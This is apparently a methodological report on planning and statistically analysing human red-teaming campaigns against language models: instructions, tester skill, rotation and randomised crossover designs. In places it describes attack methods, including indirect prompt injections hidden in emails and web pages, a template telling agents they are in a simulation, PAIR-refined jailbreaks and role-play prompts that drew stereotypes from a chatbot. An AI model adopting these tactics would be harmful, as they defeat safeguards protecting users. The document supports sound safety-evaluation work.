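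Three campaigns covered biological weapons, each with its own measure. In one, testers compared replies from GPT-5 and o3 and chose the safer one. In another, they worked with one model at a time and tried to get answers that were as complete as possible on ten scoring rubrics. In the API campaign, testers looked for jailbreaks and assessed whether the results would be of practical use. A model could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it could give less detail than its predecessor in most conversations and still have a jailbreak that makes it reveal everything.

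However, the results have no common scale, so there is no obvious way to combine a share of comparisons won, a rubric score and a number of jailbreaks into one measure of safety. The programme was also shallower than its size suggests. If the totals were close to the published minimums, each person contributed about 12 hours on average. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 in 18 harm areas. Dividing 5,000 hours equally among those areas and three kinds of access would leave about 93 hours for each combination.

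### The cost of adding categories and versions

The o1-preview campaign had five compute levels and four harm categories, which make 20 combinations, or cells. Zaremba and colleagues collected 100 successful prompts, only about five per cell.

With five successes in each of two cells, one cell would need about 3.3 times as many attempts per success as the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. (This and the following figures are additional calculations, using the same simple statistical model as for the campaign's overall results.) With 20 successes per cell, a ratio of about 1.8 would be enough. But reaching 20 successes in all 20 cells would take about 6,600 attempts at the campaign's average rate, and testers made only about 1,640. Adding a second model would double the attempts needed to about 13,000.

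Crossing the two factors is still efficient for some questions. Each category has 25 successes across the five levels, enough to detect a ratio of about 1.7 between two categories overall. Questions about combinations are harder to answer, such as whether extra reasoning helps more against requests for illicit advice than against requests for erotic content. With five successes per cell, the improvement from level 1 to level 5 would have to be about 5.5 times as large in one category as in the other to reach significance.

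An organiser who cares about such questions may do better to test fewer levels. Testing only levels 1 and 5 would leave eight cells, and getting 20 successes in each would take about 2,700 attempts. The campaign would no longer show whether most of the benefit comes at the first step up in compute, but it could give a usable answer for each category.

The o1-preview campaign left out harmless requests that look suspicious, but this category is probably worth the extra work. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and unnecessarily refused fewer harmless ones.

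### How an average can hide a weak category

Reporting one average over all the categories avoids the problem of small cells but can hide large differences between categories. Levels 2, 3 and 4 in the o1-preview campaign each took about 16 attempts per success. That average could mean 16 attempts in every category, 20 in three categories and 4 in the other, or 4 in three categories and 52 in the other. In the last case, one very resistant category would make a mostly weak model look fairly robust.

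An average result across harm categories describes a task that no real attacker faces. Someone who wants extremist material has no reason to try the model on erotic content, and an attacker who would accept any forbidden output can choose the easiest category.

Results by category can also move in opposite directions, which a single average would hide. On automated tests based on real conversations, GPT-5's faster model, gpt-5-main, was significantly better than GPT-4o on both violent and non-violent illicit requests. It was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity.

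Reporting only the weakest category can also mislead, because that category may look weakest by chance. If all four categories truly averaged 16 attempts per success, and testers collected five successes in each, the lowest of the four observed averages would typically be about 9 or 10. Publishing every category's result with its interval avoids both mistakes. If one category looks unusually weak, the organiser can check by collecting new attacks in it.

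### How instructions change the results

After choosing the categories and the target, the organiser must instruct the testers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, instructions may describe the model and its safeguards, the interface, the priority areas and how to record findings. They are often open-ended in exploratory campaigns, while in more structured ones they may specify the threat model and the report format. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists instructions among the choices that can significantly influence results, along with the team's makeup, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

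In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues tried to measure this influence. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated, and identified 13 dimensions along which instructions vary. Five concern the content of the task: how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, whether they define harm, and what they permit or forbid. Five more concern the participants: their expertise, role, incentives, time or other limits, and whether they work simultaneously. The last three are the target, the method of evaluation and the format for reporting.

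Two exercises could test the same system for the same kind of harm with almost entirely different instructions. Anthropic once told crowdworkers simply to make the AI "behave badly", while other organisers supplied lists of harms with criteria for each. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Organisers often told human testers what they must not do, but commonly told automated attackers to ignore ethical limits.

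For the simulations, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions used in exercises with human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the least specific version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

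This produced 45 instruction sets. An open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, a method in which the attacking model repeatedly revises its prompts. The researchers tried the attacks on five open models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave valid results.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
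| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, with the strongest evidence for length. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the analysis adjusted for the other factors. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions left the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones gave it useful material, while medium-length ones restricted it without helping enough. An example may have given the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may have set a boundary that triggered refusals.

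The average result for specificity is misleading. The most specific instructions succeeded slightly more often overall than the moderately specific ones, but the increase came only from psychological harm, where success rose from 16.0% to 22.7%. Success fell from 18.9% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 13.1% to 12.5% for physical harm. Naming a severe physical harm seems to have triggered the safeguards in well-protected models. On GLM-5.2, the success rate was 13.9% when the instructions mentioned only physical harm and about 5% when they were more specific.

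Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied specificity, but they used only one request at the most specific level for each kind of harm. For autonomy, it was a request for a long passage from a copyrighted novel. A different request might have given a different result, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the particular request.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because these came with the original instructions. Only the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute versions included examples, and only the Meta and UK AI Security Institute versions defined harm. Each comparison is therefore between two sets of original instructions and three others, which also differ in many ways, and having thousands of attacks does not make up for having only five sets.

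Feffer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an unnamed proprietary frontier model. With this model as the attacker, success rates rose and the effects were generally in the same direction as before. But examples and definitions were no longer significant on the main test (p = 0.08 and 0.18), and became significant only when the researchers removed the term for differences between the original instructions. When they analysed the frontier model alone as a target, length had no detectable effect (p = 0.33), although it was the strongest predictor in the main experiment. The study is good evidence that instructions can change results, but it does not reliably show how to write them.

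Most importantly for expert campaigns, the attackers were all models, and Feffer and colleagues say such simulations cannot replace research with human participants. One likely reason for the negative effect of harm definitions is that safety training makes models refuse to continue after reading them, which may not apply to people. Experts also have their own methods, can ask the organiser what an instruction means, and may ignore advice that does not work, so instructions could matter less for them than for models. But a well-paid professional may follow the stated priorities closely and never try anything else.

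Some evidence suggests that instructions affect which attacks human testers attempt. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Software generated instructions for each conversation, randomly choosing settings such as the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The researchers sorted a sample of the conversations by theme and compared them with data from earlier red-teaming exercises.

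About a quarter of the STAR conversations fell into a theme dominated by gender stereotypes, compared with about 4% in an earlier Anthropic exercise with open-ended instructions. The most common theme in the Anthropic data was requests for help with malicious acts. The two exercises had different testers and target models, so instructions may not explain the whole difference. But the main STAR themes closely matched the instructions its testers received.

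Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether the wording of instructions changes how often an attack succeeds, the question that matters most when comparing models. An organiser could test this within an ordinary campaign by writing two versions of the instructions and randomly choosing one for each batch of work. Until someone does this with experts, the safest approach is to use identical instructions for every target and publish them with the results. If publishing the full text would help attackers, organisers could describe the instructions along the 13 dimensions, which would still let readers judge whether two campaigns are comparable.

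## Selecting testers and rotating them

Two campaigns can use the same instructions and the same target but produce different success rates because different people wrote the attacks. Organisers can't correct for this by calibrating testers, since there is no language model of known robustness to check them against. They can only make sure that every target faces the same mix of testers, and measure how much those testers differ.

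### How much testers differ

Public competitions are the best source of data on this, because they attract hundreds of people and log every attempt. In one contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the 8,648 successes. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attacks from this contest, so the "human red-teamers" in that comparison may largely be about fifty people.

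Since the two shares are equal, the top 50 succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, roughly 3% of the time. They had more successes because they made more attempts, so their totals are not evidence of greater skill. But the comparison may overstate the skill of less active entrants, who could stop after beating the easy targets while others went on to harder ones.

The attacks themselves are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. Attacks in the largest group told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when entrants discovered templates of this kind. If the inventor of such a template worked on only one target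 in a small campaign, that target would look unusually weak.

A small group of entrants also stood out in the earlier agent competition, which produced about 62,000 successes. Gray Swan (2025) published the number of "unique breaks" by each of the ten best entrants. These add up to 8,955, or about 14% of all successes if each unique break was one of the 62,000. The top five all scored 924, which equals 21 models times 44 scenarios. They had probably beaten everything that counted towards the ranking, in which case their scores don't show which of the five was best.

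Crucible, a free platform where people practise attacking AI systems, had 1,674 users over 400 days. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) report in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that users made an average of 128 attempts each, but the median was only 18. One user made 37,698 attempts, about 18% of the total, while 41% of users never solved a challenge. Users who automated at least some of their attacks on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. People who write attack software may be more skilled, so the gap does not measure the benefit of automation. But a campaign that lets only some testers automate adds another difference between them.

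In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack systems to find hidden answers. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 213 of the 217 active entrants solved the first of the 11 tasks and 74 solved the last. The paper's figures imply that 123 entrants solved all ten of the other tasks, and 72 of them also solved the last one. Of the remaining 94 entrants, 2 solved the last task, although about half never tried it.

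Entrants' results barely differed on the first task but differed sharply on the last. Differences between testers are therefore likely to matter most when the target is robust. Expert campaigns on recent models usually have robust targets, small teams and few successes.

Uneven skill among testers does not always change the conclusions. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models, and about 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much more effective than others, but the researchers had assigned them to models at random, and the main results held after adjusting for each worker's ability. With 324 people, random assignment could spread skill fairly evenly between models, but it can't be relied on to do so with a team of six.

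### Attack skill and domain knowledge

The question behind a campaign determines whether it needs attack specialists, domain experts or both.

| Question | Who should attack | Who can assess the output |
|---|---|---|
| Can a skilled attacker get past the refusals? | Attack specialists | Anyone trained on the written rules |
| Can an attacker get help that would advance work on a pathogen? | Biologists paired with attack specialists | Biologists |
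| Can a novice get dangerous help? | People with neither kind of expertise | Domain experts |
| Does a medical chatbot give unsafe advice in ordinary use? | Clinicians and ordinary users | Clinicians |
| Does a model demean a particular group? | Members of that group, among others | Members of that group, among others |

In the third row, experts would be the wrong attackers because their results would overstate what a novice could do. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends including ordinary users who weren't involved in developing the product, because they may run into harms that people with an adversarial mindset overlook. It also suggests assigning specialised harms to testers with relevant expertise, such as having security experts look for jailbreaks and content related to cyberattacks.

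Some of the knowledge testers need is cultural. Microsoft also notes that most training data and safety tests are in English, and that what counts as harmful depends on the political and cultural setting. A fluent translator may miss an insult that local people would recognise.

A biologist and a jailbreaker who work together should count as one tester. If they were split up halfway through a campaign, the results from before and after the split would not be directly comparable.

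Organisers also need to check testers' skill before assigning them. Anthropic asked applicants for one programme to describe themselves as new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), most of the 405 people it invited had some experience, but not all of them became active, so readers need to know how experienced the active participants were.

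Testers' own accounts of their skill are a weak measure of it, and a short qualifying test on a model outside the campaign would be better. The test has to be hard enough to separate people. The first task in the capture-the-flag contest, for example, would have been too easy, because 98% of active entrants would have passed. The organiser can use the scores to spread strong testers evenly across targets instead of admitting only the best, because a team made up entirely of people who excelled on one older model may share the same favourite tricks.

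### What lived experience adds, and what it costs

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes testers whose expertise came from experiencing a prejudice themselves. The 20 participants had studied at universities outside Seoul, and many South Koreans regard such graduates as less able than those from universities in the capital. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

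Participants drew realistic material from their experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the model to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then gossips about the interview with a friend. The model added its own insults, calling the candidate shabby and unconfident. Participants also used their discomfort to decide which replies to pursue. They often objected to answers an outsider might have considered neutral, such as those that treated discrimination as a fact of life for the individual to overcome.

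This is good evidence that insiders can find such failures, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they find more than outsiders would. The 63% success rate also doesn't measure any model's safety, because participants chose their own targets and judged their own attacks.

Participants' distress rose even in a single session, with an effect size of 1.08 (researchers usually call 0.8 large), and negative emotions rose by almost as much. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. The reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a sense that their future might not turn out well. One participant said that succeeding "too well" had made them angry.

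The distress occurred despite careful precautions. The researchers screened applicants for signs of trauma and excluded seven. They monitored participants for distress, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, and provided a meditation break, a debriefing and access to free counselling. Most participants still viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. The study did not follow participants over time, so it is unclear how long the distress lasted or how repeated sessions would affect them.

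### How to rotate testers

Rotating testers keeps a target's result from depending on who happened to attack it. In an invented example, Dana succeeds on 20% of attempts against model A and 30% against model B, while Eli succeeds on 4% and 6%. Both succeed one and a half times as often against B as against A. The table shows their expected results if each makes 100 attempts.

| | Successes on model A | Successes on model B |
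|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pairing** | | |
| Dana | 20 of 100 | none attempted |
| Eli | none attempted | 6 of 100 |
| Overall | 20% | 6% |
| **Rotation** | | |
| Dana | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Eli | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Overall | 12% | 18% |

Model A is more robust than model B, but the fixed pairing makes it look more than three times as weak. With rotation, Dana's skill raises both models' rates, and their ratio is the correct 1.5.

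The organiser of a campaign first divides the work into *batches*. A batch is a fixed amount of work, such as 50 attempts or four hours, by one tester on one target and one harm category. It has to be long enough for the slowest kind of attack the organiser cares about.

The second step is a schedule in which every tester spends the same number of batches on each target. A schedule for four testers, two models and two harm categories could look like this:

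| Tester | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, fraud | B, fraud | B, malware | A, malware |
| 2 | B, fraud | A, malware | A, fraud | B, malware |
| 3 | A, malware | B, malware | B, fraud | A, fraud |
| 4 | B, malware | A, fraud | A, malware | B, fraud |

Each tester covers all four combinations, and every batch includes all four, so a change to a model's software halfway through would not affect only one category. Organizers should assign testers to rows at random. Domain experts can stay in their own field and rotate only between models, which is enough for a fair comparison.

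The third step is the handover, when the tester finishes a batch and files the prompts, the replies, the number of attempts and a note on any attack still in progress. In a discovery campaign, the next tester can read the notes and continue, but in a measurement campaign they should start afresh, because otherwise a success would be partly someone else's work. Microsoft advises giving testers who switch to a new harm time to learn its instructions. That time should be the same for every target.

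The organiser also has to decide what testers may share with each other. Microsoft suggests a shared spreadsheet so that testers can get ideas from each other's examples and avoid duplicates. This is sensible for discovery, but in a measurement campaign testers would reuse each other's successful attacks, making the targets tested later look weaker. They should therefore keep working prompts, tactics and guesses about the targets to themselves until the last batch ends. They can still report technical faults, ask what an instruction means and talk about how the work is affecting them. Any clarification given to one tester should go to all of them.

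Rotation works only if each tester makes a similar number of attempts on each target. If Dana made 80 attempts on A and 20 on B, A would again look too weak. Imbalance is especially likely when a campaign stops after a fixed number of successes, because the best tester may supply most of them before the others have had a turn. Limiting how many successes each tester can contribute per target would help.

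### How many independent attempts a campaign has

Testers have habits, so their attempts are not independent. One participant in the stereotype study used role-play in five of eight attacks. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per tester, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same tester. If all testers are equally good and their attempts are independent, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If the result of each tester's first attempt determined the results of all the others, ρ would be 1 and the design effect would be m, so each tester would count as a single observation.

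Even large differences in skill can produce a small ρ. Suppose half the testers are like Dana, who succeeds on 20% of attempts against model A, and half are like Eli, who succeeds on 4%. When testers differ only in their success rates, ρ is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average, here 12%. So ρ is 0.0064 ÷ 0.1056, or about 0.06.

Suppose 40 such testers each make 41 attempts on this model, for a total of 1,640, about the size of the o1-preview campaign. The design effect is 1 + 40 × 0.06 = 3.4. The 1,640 attempts therefore give about as much precision as 480 independent ones, and the 95% interval around the 12% success rate widens from ±1.6 to ±2.9 percentage points.

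Recruiting more testers helps more than asking the same testers for more attempts. If 164 testers made ten attempts each, the same 1,640 attempts would be equivalent to about 1,060 independent ones. With 40 testers, the total could never be equivalent to more than 40 ÷ 0.06, or about 670, however many attempts they made.

The formula also assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts. Otherwise, m should be the sum of the squares of the testers' attempt counts, divided by the total number of attempts. On Crucible, the most active user alone would raise m from the average of 128 to more than 6,600. Limiting the attempts each tester can make prevents one tester from dominating a campaign like this.

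When testers rotate between targets, any advantage a tester has equally on both cancels out when the analyst subtracts one target's success rate from the other's. The variance of the difference is then multiplied by about 1 − ρ, or 0.94 in this example, instead of 3.4. A campaign with fixed pairings would need about 3.6 times as many testers for the same precision. The average success rate of a rotated campaign still has the full design effect, because it depends on who was on the team.

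In the o1-preview results, with 41 attempts per tester and no rotation, a ρ of only about 0.011 would add 45% to the variance, enough to make the gap between the lowest and highest compute levels uncertain.

### Treating testers as a random effect

An analyst can also include the testers directly in the statistical model. For results that are either successes or failures, a common choice is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = target effect + tester effect

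where p is the chance that a given tester succeeds against a given target. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predicted chances between 0 and 1. The target effect is what the campaign wants to know.

The tester effect can be *fixed* or *random*. Fixed effects give a separate estimate for each tester, and the conclusions apply only to those people. Random effects treat the testers as a sample from a larger population of similar people and estimate how widely skill varies in it. The estimate for someone with only a few attempts stays close to the average, so three lucky successes do not make that person look exceptionally skilled. With random effects, the interval for an average success rate also allows for another team having been better or worse.

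Ganguli and colleagues used a model of this kind to check their results. They gave each worker a random effect and adjusted for the target model's size and safety training, the recruitment platform and how harmful the worker's stated aim was, but they assumed that a worker's advantage was the same on every target. This may be wrong if, for example, one tester is good at long role-plays and only one of the targets is vulnerable to them. An analyst can allow for this by adding a random effect for each combination of tester and target, if testers made enough attempts on each target.

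If Dana attacks only model A and Eli attacks only model B, no analysis, including one with a random effect for tester, can separate the testers' skill from the models' weaknesses. With several testers per target but no rotation, a random-effects analysis can give a valid estimate of the difference between targets, though often with a very wide interval. It also estimates the spread of skill poorly when there are only five or six testers. In a team that small, the organiser can publish each tester's results on each target so readers can see whether the same target was weaker for everyone.

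Organisers choose expert testers for their skill, so when an analysis treats testers as a random effect, its results apply to similar experts and not to the public. For some threats, the average expert matters less than the best one, because a single person can publish a jailbreak for others to copy.

### The case against rotation

Rotation can interrupt attacks that need time. On Crucible, 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. The hardest challenge had a success rate of 0.03%. If every attempt had that chance, 50 attempts would all fail about 98.5% of the time. A tester who is moved just as they start to understand a target's behaviour may miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find.

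Rotation also spreads tactics between conditions. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, entrants could switch freely between models and adapt an attack that had worked on one for use on another. Rotation makes this switching part of the campaign's design. Testers bring the tricks they learn on a weak model to a strong one, which may make the two models look more alike than they would if separate groups attacked them.

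The third objection is that rotation favours breadth over depth. If each new assignment takes an hour to learn, a tester with 16 hours and four assignments has 12 hours left for attacks, compared with 15 for a tester who keeps one assignment. The lost hours may be the valuable ones, because they come when the tester has run out of familiar tricks and has to invent new ones.

These are strong objections to frequent rotation, but a comparison of two models needs only one switch per tester. The organiser can make each batch last for days and let testers finish an attack in progress, up to a limit that is the same for every target. If the aim is to find the deepest flaw in one model, there is little reason to rotate testers, because nothing is being compared. A developer can run a separate discovery campaign in which a few specialists work on the model for weeks.

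The spread of tactics is harder to prevent, but an analyst can check for it. In the first batch, nobody has yet attacked another target, so the results can't reflect anything learned elsewhere in the campaign. If they show a difference in the same direction as the full results, carry-over is probably not responsible for it. Giving each tester a single target avoids the problem but, in the example above, needs 3.6 times as many people. This may be feasible for an open competition, but few organisers could find that many experts in biological weapons.

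Rotation can also give testers relief from harmful material. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who protect content moderators, then encouraged their own workers to take breaks and consider alternating with less harmful tasks. They also let workers avoid topics that upset them. Fifteen people who reviewed the conversations afterwards reported little distress, averaging 0.31 for "upset" on a scale from 0 to 4. They were reviewing conversations on a range of topics, so the result does not contradict the much greater distress of people who had to provoke insults about themselves.

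Neither study tested whether rotation reduces distress. Rotation could also do harm by exposing the whole team to material that only a few volunteers would otherwise have seen. A safer schedule would separate the distressing requests with batches of harmless ones, which the campaign needs anyway to check whether a model refuses too much. The stereotype study also recommends treating safe replies as achievements, so that testers do not feel successful only when a model insults them.

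Testers must be free to refuse a category, even though this leaves gaps in the schedule. A tester who drops a category should drop it for every model, and the analyst should exclude that tester's earlier results in the category from the comparison. Otherwise the comparison could include the best attacker's results for one model but not for another.

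## Random assignment and the order of testing

Rotation gives every target the same mix of testers, but someone still has to decide who attacks which target and when. Suppose an organiser rotates six testers between two models and always schedules the newer model in the afternoon, when its servers are free. If the testers are tired by then, the newer model will look more robust than it is. An organiser who foresaw this could test each model equally often in the morning and afternoon. But no organiser can balance the schedule for unforeseen problems, such as a jailbreak posted online in the second week or a fault that slows one interface on Tuesdays, and these could bias the comparison in the same way.

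Random assignment lets chance decide which tester attacks which target, or in what order. A random draw does not depend on tiredness, skill or the news, so none of these can be systematically linked to one target. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, says that avoiding this kind of bias is usually the most important benefit of randomisation. Randomisation also lets researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a given result.

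Suppose an organiser randomly assigns three of six testers to model A and the other three to model B, and the three highest scores all come from testers on B. If the models were equally robust, each tester would have scored the same on either. Only one of the 20 possible assignments puts the three best scorers on B, so the probability of this result would be 5%. The calculation relies only on the random assignment, so each tester's attempts need not be independent of one another.

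Randomisation makes groups similar on average, but in a small campaign they can still differ by chance. If two of the six testers are much better than the rest, there is a 40% chance that both will be assigned to the same model. The CONSORT guide says that simple randomisation can usually be trusted in trials with several hundred participants, and suggests restricting the randomisation in trials with fewer than about 200, as nearly all expert campaigns have.

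### What to randomise

| Unit | What chance decides | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Which single target each person attacks | One overall result per tester |
| Session | Which target a tester faces in each sitting | Each tester's sessions with one another, allowing for their order |
| Conversation | Which target answers each new conversation | Conversations by the same tester |
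| Request | Which target a tester must get a given harmful answer from | Results for the same request on different targets |

The analysis has to use the same unit as the random assignment. If an organiser randomly assigns ten testers to two models and each tester makes 100 attempts, the randomly assigned units are the ten testers, not the 1,000 attempts.

Randomising over smaller units gives more random assignments, but it also changes the task. A tester who may face a different model in every conversation cannot learn how any one of them behaves, so randomising by conversation suits short attacks by crowdworkers better than patient work by experts. Randomising by request helps when some requests are much harder than others. But a tester who tries the same request on two models can reuse the wording, so it is better to give each tester half the requests on model A and the other half on model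 B, then swap the halves for the next tester. For experts, randomising by session is usually best, because a session is long enough for a serious attack and each person can still face every target.

### One target per tester, or all of them

In a *parallel* design, the organiser randomly assigns each tester one target to attack. In a *crossover* design, each tester attacks every target in random order.

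The crossover is more precise because it compares testers with themselves. Let σ² be the variance of testers' success rates on one target, and r the correlation between the same tester's rates on two targets. With N testers, the variance of the estimated difference between the targets is

parallel: 4σ² ÷ N

crossover: 2σ²(1 − r) ÷ N

If r is zero, the crossover needs half as many testers as the parallel design, but each makes twice as many attempts, so the total is the same. The crossover needs fewer attempts in total only if r is above zero. In the earlier example of Dana and Eli, batches of 20 attempts would give an r of about 0.56, and a crossover with 18 such testers would be about as precise as a parallel design with 80. If testers' performance varied a lot from day to day and r were only 0.3, the crossover would need 28 testers.

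When each tester attacks both models, practice on the first can affect results on the second, a problem called carry-over. The table below shows success rates from an invented campaign where an unpractised tester's true rate is 10% on model A and 15% on model B.

| What testers learn in session 1 | A first, then B | B first, then A | Average estimate of B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 10%, B 15% | B 15%, A 10% | 5 points |
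| Practice adds 4 points, whichever model came first | A 10%, B 19% | B 15%, A 14% | 5 points |
| Attacking A adds 2 points, attacking B adds 8 | A 10%, B 17% | B 15%, A 18% | 2 points |

If equal numbers of testers follow each order, general practice does not bias the comparison, because it helps attacks on both models equally. Bias arises when testers learn more from one model than from the other. In the last row, testers discover tricks on the weaker model B and then use them on A, which hides more than half of the true difference.

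Recruiting more testers reduces random error but not this bias. If testers varied as much as Dana and Eli and each made 40 attempts in total, a three-point bias would make the crossover less accurate on average than the parallel design once the campaign had more than about 28 testers. With a one-point bias, that threshold would be about 250. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* reports simulations of medical trials in which the parallel design also outperformed the crossover when carry-over was very large and the sample was big enough. Most expert teams are small, so the crossover is usually the better choice unless the organiser expects strong carry-over.

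Doctors deal with carry-over by leaving a "washout" period between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body, but testers can't unlearn a jailbreak in the same way. Researchers who study programmers have the same difficulty. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments and found that only three had a washout period, one of which lasted 30 minutes. Only about 3% included carry-over in the statistical analysis, even though every study in the review cited guidelines that recommend doing so. Varying the order only spreads the effect across the conditions, though some researchers assumed it had removed the problem.

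In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, an extension of the medical guidelines to crossover trials, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) warn against testing for carry-over and discarding the second session if the test is significant. Comparing only the first session in that case gives biased answers because its results also enter the carry-over test. If the people who start on model B happen to be unusually good, their scores can make the test significant and also exaggerate B's weakness in the first-session comparison. It is safer to decide in advance to report both the full comparison and the first-session comparison, whatever they show.

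Dwan and colleagues also consider crossover trials unsuitable for conditions that a treatment can cure, because a cured patient has nothing left for the second treatment to improve. A universal jailbreak causes a similar problem in red-teaming. A tester who finds one in the first session may break every later target within minutes, and those results are weak evidence of how hard the targets would have been to break from scratch.

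### Ordering five targets

Two targets can be tested in only two orders, while five can be tested in 120. An organiser could draw an order at random for each tester. With 40 testers and five targets, however, the number who start on any one target could easily be anywhere from 3 to 13, when an even split would be 8.

A *Latin square* fixes this. It is a grid in which every target appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is the order a tester follows, and each column is a session. The left column of the table below shows the simplest Latin square for five targets, such as the five compute levels of o1-preview.

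| Simple Latin square | Williams design, orders 1 to 5 | Williams design, orders 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 5 3 4 | 4 3 5 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | 5 4 1 3 2 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 4 2 5 1 | 1 5 2 4 3 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 4 5 3 1 2 | 2 1 3 5 4 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 5 1 4 2 3 | 3 2 4 1 5 |

If eight testers follow each order, every level has eight testers in every session, so practice and fatigue affect all the levels equally. But the square does not balance which level follows which. Level 1 comes straight after level 5 in four of the five orders and never comes straight after level 2, 3 or 4. If testers develop especially strong attacks against level 5, most of them would use those attacks on level 1 next, and level 1 would look weaker than it is.

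Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to fix this. If the number of targets is even, a design can use as many orders as there are targets and have each target come immediately after every other target equally often. If the number is odd, the design needs twice as many orders, so five targets need ten. The table's second set of five orders is the first set reversed. Across all ten orders, each target comes immediately after every other target exactly twice.

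The analyst can then estimate carry-over separately, by adding two terms to the model from the previous section:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = target effect + tester effect + session effect + effect of the previous target

This works well only if an earlier target's influence is about the same whichever target comes next, and fades after one session. Neither is likely to be quite true, since testers remember a good trick for weeks. Williams also described designs that balance all the earlier targets, not just the last one. For five targets these need 20 orders, so a campaign with 40 testers could assign two to each. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effect* (Williams, 1950) covers the case in which pairs of earlier treatments matter.

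Another option is to repeat the last target, so that a tester attacks levels 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 and then 4 again. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call this a *strongly balanced* design, because each condition then follows every condition, including itself, equally often. The extra session shows how much testers improve when they stay on the same target, but it makes the campaign a fifth longer.

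### Stratifying, concealing and fixing the plan

*Stratifying* a campaign by harm category means making a separate random draw within each category. Without this, chance could give one target most of the fraud sessions and another most of the self-harm sessions, and the difference between categories would look like a difference between targets. Forty testers suit a campaign with five targets and four categories well, because the organiser can randomly assign ten to each category (or let domain experts stay in their own) and give each of the ten a different order from the Williams design. Each category then has its own complete, balanced comparison of the targets, but it depends on only ten people.

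Stratifying works only if the draw within each category is restricted to keep the numbers even. Organisers often do this with *blocks*. In a block of four, two testers get model A and two get model B, in random order. But anyone who knows the block size and has seen the first three assignments can work out the fourth. The CONSORT guide recommends larger blocks or randomly varied block sizes, and cites a study of 179 unblinded medical trials in which small blocks were associated with people subverting the assignment.

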